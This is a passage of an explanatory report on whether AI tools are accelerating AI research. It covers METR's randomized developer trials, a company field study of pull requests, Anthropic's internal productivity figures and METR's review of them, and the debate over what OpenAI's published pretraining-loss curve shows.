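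A laboratory could benefit even before Claude chose better than its researchers overall. If a researcher asked Claude for a second opinion and could recognise the better suggestion, this would prevent some detours without replacing any good decisions. Recognising the better suggestion is difficult because a working researcher, unlike the judge in Anthropic's experiment, doesn't know how the session will end.

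### METR's trials with developers

People still direct much of the research at AI companies, so their output with AI tools matters at least as much as what AI can do alone. The most rigorous way to measure how AI tools affect that output is to randomize when people can use them. In METR's developer trials, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The programmers recorded how long each task took.

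In the first trial, run between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them faster. The 19% figure is now out of date as an estimate of how AI tools affect speed, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity, including those in the staff surveys that AI companies publish.

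In February, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in a second trial, which had started in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

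These estimates are probably too low. Some people declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

For example, suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI saves about 25% of the time. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, even a perfectly run trial will show a saving of only 10%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for the task that was left out.

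For this reason METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound on the true effect. It is harder to tell whether other errors raise or lower the estimate. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

METR is considering running shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or assigning the tasks itself so that developers can't hold any back. It is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from picking tasks, but it would make recruitment harder still, because half the volunteers would have to give up AI completely.

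Even a perfect version of the trial would measure only the time taken by particular programming tasks. It would show how much labour AI saves in writing research code, but not whether people used the saved time to find better training methods. It would also miss projects that researchers attempt only because AI has reduced the work involved.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Field studies follow people in their normal jobs, where nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a public goal of doubling, within 12 months, the number of pull requests that engineers merged.

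The company reached its target in the tenth month, and much else changed along the way:

| Measure | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
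| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

A public target gives people a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and his colleagues found little sign of this. Pull requests got larger, features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output hardly rose when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and continued to rise with use.

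To estimate AI's part in the doubling, the study compared each developer's change in output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If an adopter went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect would be 1.25-fold, because the adopter would presumably have reached 24 anyway. For the company studied, the most cautious version of this calculation gives an effect of about 1.5-fold.

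Everyone saw the remaining growth at about the same time, in early 2026. AI may have caused some of it too, for instance through automated review or better models that everybody used, but comparing colleagues can't detect an effect they share. He et al. therefore put AI's effect between about 1.5-fold and the full 2.09-fold. The heaviest users produced about three times as much after adopting AI and light users gained nothing, though the heavy users may have used AI more because they already had more work to do.

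Anthropic released three important coding models during the study, and He and colleagues checked whether AI users' lead over non-users grew after each release, which comes close to testing whether each new model helps more than the last. They found no clear additional gain, but the evidence is weak because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and the company's records don't show which model each developer was using.

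The company was a favourable setting for AI because it didn't limit what developers could spend on it. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, although $856 is small compared with an engineer's salary. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. He and colleagues note that this difference could help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, whose developers worked on mature projects.

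Reviewers struggled to keep up because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review. Changes that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The company coped by letting automated reviewers do more and by accepting more approvals that had no comments. Reversals of earlier changes did not become more common, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but slower damage, such as code that nobody understands, might take years to appear.

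Experiments are an equivalent bottleneck in AI research. The software company used automated review to move much of its queue onto machines at little cost, but a research laboratory can do this only when a cheap test reliably predicts what will work in a large training run.

A count of merged changes also doesn't measure how valuable the new code was, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If a company merged twice as many changes but its customers used only 1.3 times as many new features, the count would greatly overstate the gain. An AI laboratory might lose less of the gain between merging code and using it. Customers have limited time to try new software, whereas only the team that trains the next model needs to adopt a better training method.

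## Records from inside AI companies and METR's review of Anthropic

AI companies keep similar records of their own engineers' work and publish some of them. Several of Anthropic's figures rose sharply during 2026:

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (by June) | Over 90% (September) |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter) | Over 45 times (third quarter) |
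| Staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their output | 4 times (March) | About 12 times (October) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

Tom's Hardware reported the 80% figure when Anthropic released it. The later figures for code come from Anthropic's October securities filing, and the figures in the last row come from its September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

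The share of code has little room left to rise, so it will become less useful for measuring further progress. The volume of code can overstate progress, and Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If the 45-fold figure counts the same thing, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that research grew as much.

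The last row comes closest to what the feedback loop requires, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter was.

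Besides the 100-fold growth in coding inference mentioned earlier, OpenAI has published a chart of token spending per researcher. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks before. The cost to OpenAI might be a tenth of that. Spending on this scale suggests that researchers find the help valuable, but it doesn't measure how much they gained from it.

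AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is Google's most comparable figure. Unlike the usage figures, it measures an improvement in model training, but it covers only one project.

### From lines of code to research speed

Under Amdahl's law, if researchers spend half their time coding and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects they finish.

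An eightfold rise in code doesn't fit this picture, because twice as many projects need only twice as much code. Either extra code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs ten quick experiments instead of carefully choosing one, or much of the new code has little value.

In the July calculation mentioned earlier, Kwa started from the first explanation. He used a standard economic formula:

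research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable, and assumed that AI gave no help with anything but code. Eight times as much code then multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or 2.83. He also tried other assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain in a researcher's output |
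|---|---|
| Standard formula | 2.83-fold |
| Code replaces other work somewhat more or less easily | 2.75- to 2.91-fold |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code | 2.33- to 2.66-fold |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84- to 2.08-fold |

The second row has a narrow range because differences in coding speed are offset by differences in time spent coding. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will have moved time out of coding, so they must be coding more than 20 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they will have moved almost all their time into coding, so a fourfold speed-up is enough. Their total output rises about threefold in both cases.

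The 1.83 in the last row is a very uncertain estimate from METR's first developer trial. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase at Anthropic, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to 5.8 times one quarter later. His central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain.

His METR colleague Nate Rush thinks this relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula would then give a gain of about 1.6 times. Some of the code also goes into products, so a gain for the company's engineers may not benefit its research.

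Even if a 2.8-fold gain per researcher is real, research would speed up by less than that, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.83-fold gain in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research takes a 3.5-fold gain in labour. This may explain why Anthropic wrote in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, while Kwa's estimates for individual researchers were above 2.

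### Asking researchers instead

The 349 technical workers in METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value. For example, if AI lets a researcher build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard is worth only an hour of ordinary work, the researcher has done the task ten times as fast without producing more value than usual in that hour.

Even the median gains in value, of 1.4 to 2 times, may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in METR's first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical. METR recommends that AI companies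 ask about value, and ask managers before individual engineers.

Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Taken literally, Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this means Anthropic would be equally happy with employees who had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considers that very unlikely.

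The 12-fold figure is even less rigorous. It comes from informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack, where staff voted with emoji reactions. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave the figure little weight because staff had hardly deliberated.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November assessment, METR tried to measure the pace of progress. At Anthropic's invitation, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models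 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Claude models' scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
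| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, so it did in one year what would previously have taken nearly two. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, scores have recently been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the speedup.

The second row matters more than the 95% interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. This problem grows as models approach full marks on the older benchmarks, because fewer hard tasks are left to distinguish between them.

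Including the newest unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. These later internal models make a lasting change in the pace of Anthropic's progress more plausible. The public models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace.

METR based its overall judgement of about 2 on more than these scores, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the judgement upward.

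The team was less certain about the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas.

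AI was mainly helping people do research. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff reported "signs of life". Claude's 26% share of research work is consistent with METR's judgment if the work Claude leads is mostly less important or still needs a lot of human help.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how METR weighed, for example, a shortage of chips for experiments.

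Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a method that speeds up research at one company would probably do so at another. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR for the 80% estimate.

A few details of the process affect how much readers can rely on that word. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

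### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have speeded up researchers by more than that. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates by how much:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
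2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows only as before, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. This brings Cotra to roughly tenfold.

Tenfold is close to the 12-fold estimate from Anthropic's staff, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra thinks substantially higher or lower values are plausible and the polls were casual. Greenblatt's rule requires only a 3.5-fold gain in labour for a doubling, because it applies to the pace of research as a whole and leaves out steps 1 and 3. Applying Kwa's formula to the 45-fold rise in code gives an estimate of 6.7-fold, without adjusting for wordy or useless code. These methods all suggest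 that AI now helps Anthropic's researchers substantially, but the estimates differ too much to use in a growth model with any confidence.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, which covered February to July, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for its best tests.

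The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when more capable models require stronger precautions. According to Cotra, under the July version Anthropic reaches the threshold for dramatic acceleration if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

METR also read the private version of the risk report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

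METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had also agreed that the models covered by Anthropic's February risk report posed very little risk of this kind, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

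Part of the dispute over the factor of 2 may come from using different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace of progress with its past pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) compares it with the pace the company would have now without AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), even though progress is twice as fast as before.

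Cotra describes the policy as using the comparison with the past, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold by that standard. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic used the more cautious wording "may imminently meet" in its stock-market filing.

### Did Anthropic just start reinforcement learning late?

The most serious objection to METR's reading concerns the cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's index shows an earlier acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the best scores began rising about twice as fast. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that this earlier acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their old pace until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast.

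Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, and got the same benefit later. On this view, each company sped up once. The pace of improvement in the industry's best scores did not double a second time, as it might have if coding agents had added to the acceleration from reasoning models. Nobody credited agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not good enough then.

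This would also explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. If they had already sped up before October 2025, including them would make the later change look smaller. METR suggests two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as a reason its estimate might be too high.

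METR partly agrees with the objection, since it thinks factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. It claims that AI is the main reason progress is still fast a year later, but the public evidence for that is limited. The finding on training compute rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which Anthropic only began expanding its training runs faster. But the company could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without changing the growth of the total. The internal models suggest a lasting change, but OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 lasted too. The researchers' accounts are good evidence that AI helps, but not that it accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

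METR saw much better evidence than this. Anthropic gave it separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, including the compute used for each, which could show whether the gains came mostly from reinforcement learning. Since most of the informative evidence is redacted, outsiders can't check how well it answers the objection. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

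A mixture of causes would also fit the public scores. dprkay got a good fit by assuming a jump with the larger Mythos models, then progress at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old pace. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

The explanations lead to different predictions for the next few models. If Anthropic was only late to reinforcement learning, its progress should settle at the new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is now driving the acceleration, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve, and other companies with equally good coding agents should speed up too. Pretraining may be a cleaner test than benchmark scores because it comes before reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its own record of pretraining loss in November.

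## Trends in capability and pretraining loss, and their rival explanations

The industry's 2024 acceleration, like Anthropic's later speed-up, could have come from a feedback loop or from a better training method. A feedback loop strong enough to sustain its own acceleration would keep making the curve of progress steeper, while a better training method would steepen it only once. Epoch AI tested curves of both shapes in a study published in April 2026.

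### One bend or a steadily steeper curve

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. The slowest-growing curve was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, as an intelligence explosion in the strict sense would.

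A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction errors for the next six months. It then added one more model and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, two separate straight lines made the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

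In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The April date is five months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster trend. Two joined lines can only approximate a jump by bending before it, which may explain the early date. The scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain.

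The two-line result weakly favours a change of method. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had succeeded when it chose to test the split. The table shows how hard it is to tell the shapes apart. The first row uses Epoch AI's rates, with the bend after two years, and the second uses an invented curve whose pace rises by 35% every year.

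| Total ECI points gained after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bend | 8 | 16 | 31 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| Steadily steeper | 7 | 16 | 29 | 46 | 70 | 101 |

For four years the curves differ by at most two points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. After six years the curves are 25 points apart.

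The timing is better evidence that AI-assisted research did not cause the 2024 acceleration. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Popst argues that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before coding models could have helped researchers much. Popst suggests that developers were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which would make the acceleration temporary. For instance, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero could have grown about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. After that, it could have kept growing quickly only if the whole training budget also grew quickly.

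A change of method can still be part of the loop, since reinforcement learning made the data route usable on a large scale. Such a change could permanently raise the rate of progress without causing it to keep accelerating.

The acceleration may also apply only to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. This limit would matter less for the feedback loop than for the wider economy, because much of AI research is programming. However, it is unclear whether AI also began improving faster at choosing research questions or judging ambiguous results.

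### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss can help separate the causes, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. To measure it, developers give a model text it has not seen and look up the probability it gave each token that actually came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI calls this average log-perplexity. If a model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, its loss would be (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3, or about 1.03. A perfect predictor would score 0.

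AI companies rarely publish these figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI released them for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from its own codebase. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict data, and that other training methods mostly harness it.

The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the correct next token.

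| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models from which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Small differences in loss compound over long texts. On average, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives a 1,000-token program about 10^65 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 gives it.

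The last row is a forecast with little support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier pace and about five months at the later one. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*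 (2026).

Loss fell unevenly over the period covered by the slow first line. GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5 within about a year and had a loss 0.08 lower, an improvement that would take more than three and a half years at the line's rate of 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz notes that the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The fast fall in 2026 may therefore be partly a recovery from a stall.

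GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI could already get a lower loss by training a bigger model, so the shape of its loss curve depends partly on which model sizes it chose to release.

### Compute, people or AI

The extra compute that the break would require depends on how fast pretraining was growing before it. Suppose each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by the same amount. If effective compute had been growing threefold a year, it would have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast, which is not credible. But if pretraining had almost stalled, with effective compute growing only 1.4-fold a year, 11-fold growth would be enough. A company might manage that for a year by combining a much larger training run with better methods and data. Both estimates of the required growth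 are somewhat too low, because each doubling tends to lower the loss by less than the one before.

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a catch-up of this kind should be the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could use all the ideas its researchers had accumulated, as well as chips that earlier runs had not needed. gw estimates that GPT-6.2's pretraining came five to six months after Spud's, which leaves time for another large run of three to four months.

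This explains both the long plateau and the date of the break, but gw doesn't claim to have proved it. The argument relies on public remarks and outsiders' estimates of how long training takes.

AI-assisted research is harder to reconcile with the date as an explanation. If a large run takes three to four months, OpenAI must have settled most of the methods for a March 2026 model by late 2025. According to Popst, coding models had only just become useful to researchers then. AI could have contributed much more to later models, given how quickly OpenAI's internal coding inference grew in the first half of 2026. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

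The research that lowers pretraining loss may be mostly work on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. The newer data reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, while the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. These runs used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model takes, so the balance may differ at full scale. But if data matters this much, AI could contribute to pretraining by selecting and rewriting text, even before it can invent new algorithms.

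### Could the break be an artefact?

Changes in data can also make the loss misleading. If OpenAI put more code into its training data, its models would get better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at everything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and found that the three were strongly correlated. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI may have changed its data mix more than those models' developers did.

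Another possible distortion comes from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. This could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was. It can't explain the rapid fall in loss that began in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

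Ord, too, is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Scores on a small test set are a less reliable guide to performance on other text. But all the models were scored on the same test set, so an unlucky choice of code is unlikely to have produced a series of improvements starting in 2026.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provides a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, though a smaller cause common to both companies, such as help from AI or better chips, may also have contributed. The companies used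 different test data, so the losses themselves are not comparable.

The evidence as a whole best fits a catch-up in which people supplied most of the ideas and larger training runs increased their effect. AI may have contributed to the later part of the fall in loss, but the loss curve alone can't show how much.

### What loss misses

Capability can also rise with little change in pretraining loss. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gain is about a year and a half of progress at the pace since 2024, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

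Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is also that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. His other objections concern Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits to loss, which each would commit not to pass until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with the proposal. Developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. The second problem resembles gw's account of OpenAI, in which research can accumulate for years while the loss stays flat, then take effect all at once in the next large run.

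To estimate how much progress came without lower loss, Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of the same 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release dates. At equal loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss. The proportion could differ for the leading closed models.

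The two kinds of measure also diverge in 2026. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break when OpenAI's loss does, though Anthropic's version of the ECI sped up in late 2025 for disputed reasons. Techkoll describes a 5 December note in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested this might be because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Both indices allow long outputs, so a model that uses those tokens better can score higher even if its loss hardly changes.

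For example, suppose the ECI rises by 15 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 2 of those points come from lower loss and 13 from better use of tokens. In 2026, 11 come from lower loss and 4 from better use of tokens. The loss curve would have a sharp break even though the ECI rose at a steady rate.

METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis requires a slowdown in one kind of progress to offset most of the speed-up in the other. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but there is no direct evidence that it did. A simpler explanation is that growth in the ECI may have sped up, but not by enough to detect yet. If its pace had risen from 15 to 20 points a year in February, the difference by November would be less than four points, about half the width of the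 confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro.

If METR's hypothesis is correct, faster pretraining had not yet sped up overall progress. The feedback loop would accelerate only if the better base models eventually improved research enough to more than offset slower gains elsewhere.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the 2026 models continued the earlier curve, larger runs would be enough to explain the break. If they had lower losses than the curve predicts, methods or data must have improved as well. Other explanations call for different data:

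| Explanation | Data that would support it | Data that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | The 2026 models continue the earlier curve of loss against compute | Newer models reach a lower loss with the same compute |
| A backlog of human research | Most of the important ideas date from 2024 and 2025, and the fall in loss soon slows | Most of the ideas date from 2026, and the loss keeps falling as fast |
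| AI-assisted research | Methods found with AI account for a growing share of the improvement | Removing those methods from a training run hardly changes the loss |
| A measurement artefact | The break shrinks when OpenAI measures loss per character on several new sets of text | The break is just as large on every set |

Davidson has also called on AI companies to publish data that would help show whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Davidson's example is to test old and new methods with the same amount of compute every few months, which would remove the effect of larger runs. To distinguish new contributions by AI from a backlog of human ideas, a company would also need a dated record of who or what found each improvement, like the one METR compiled for the NanoGPT speedrun.

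## Estimates of the limits set by compute, experiments and money

A person or model that finds an improvement usually has to test it, and tests need chips. If a laboratory could suddenly run a million AI researchers but had no more compute for experiments, and every idea needed a large training run, nearly all of those researchers would be waiting for compute. Sceptics conclude that the software loop can't accelerate by itself. Whether they are right depends on how many experiments the researchers could replace with better thinking.

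### When labour can replace chips

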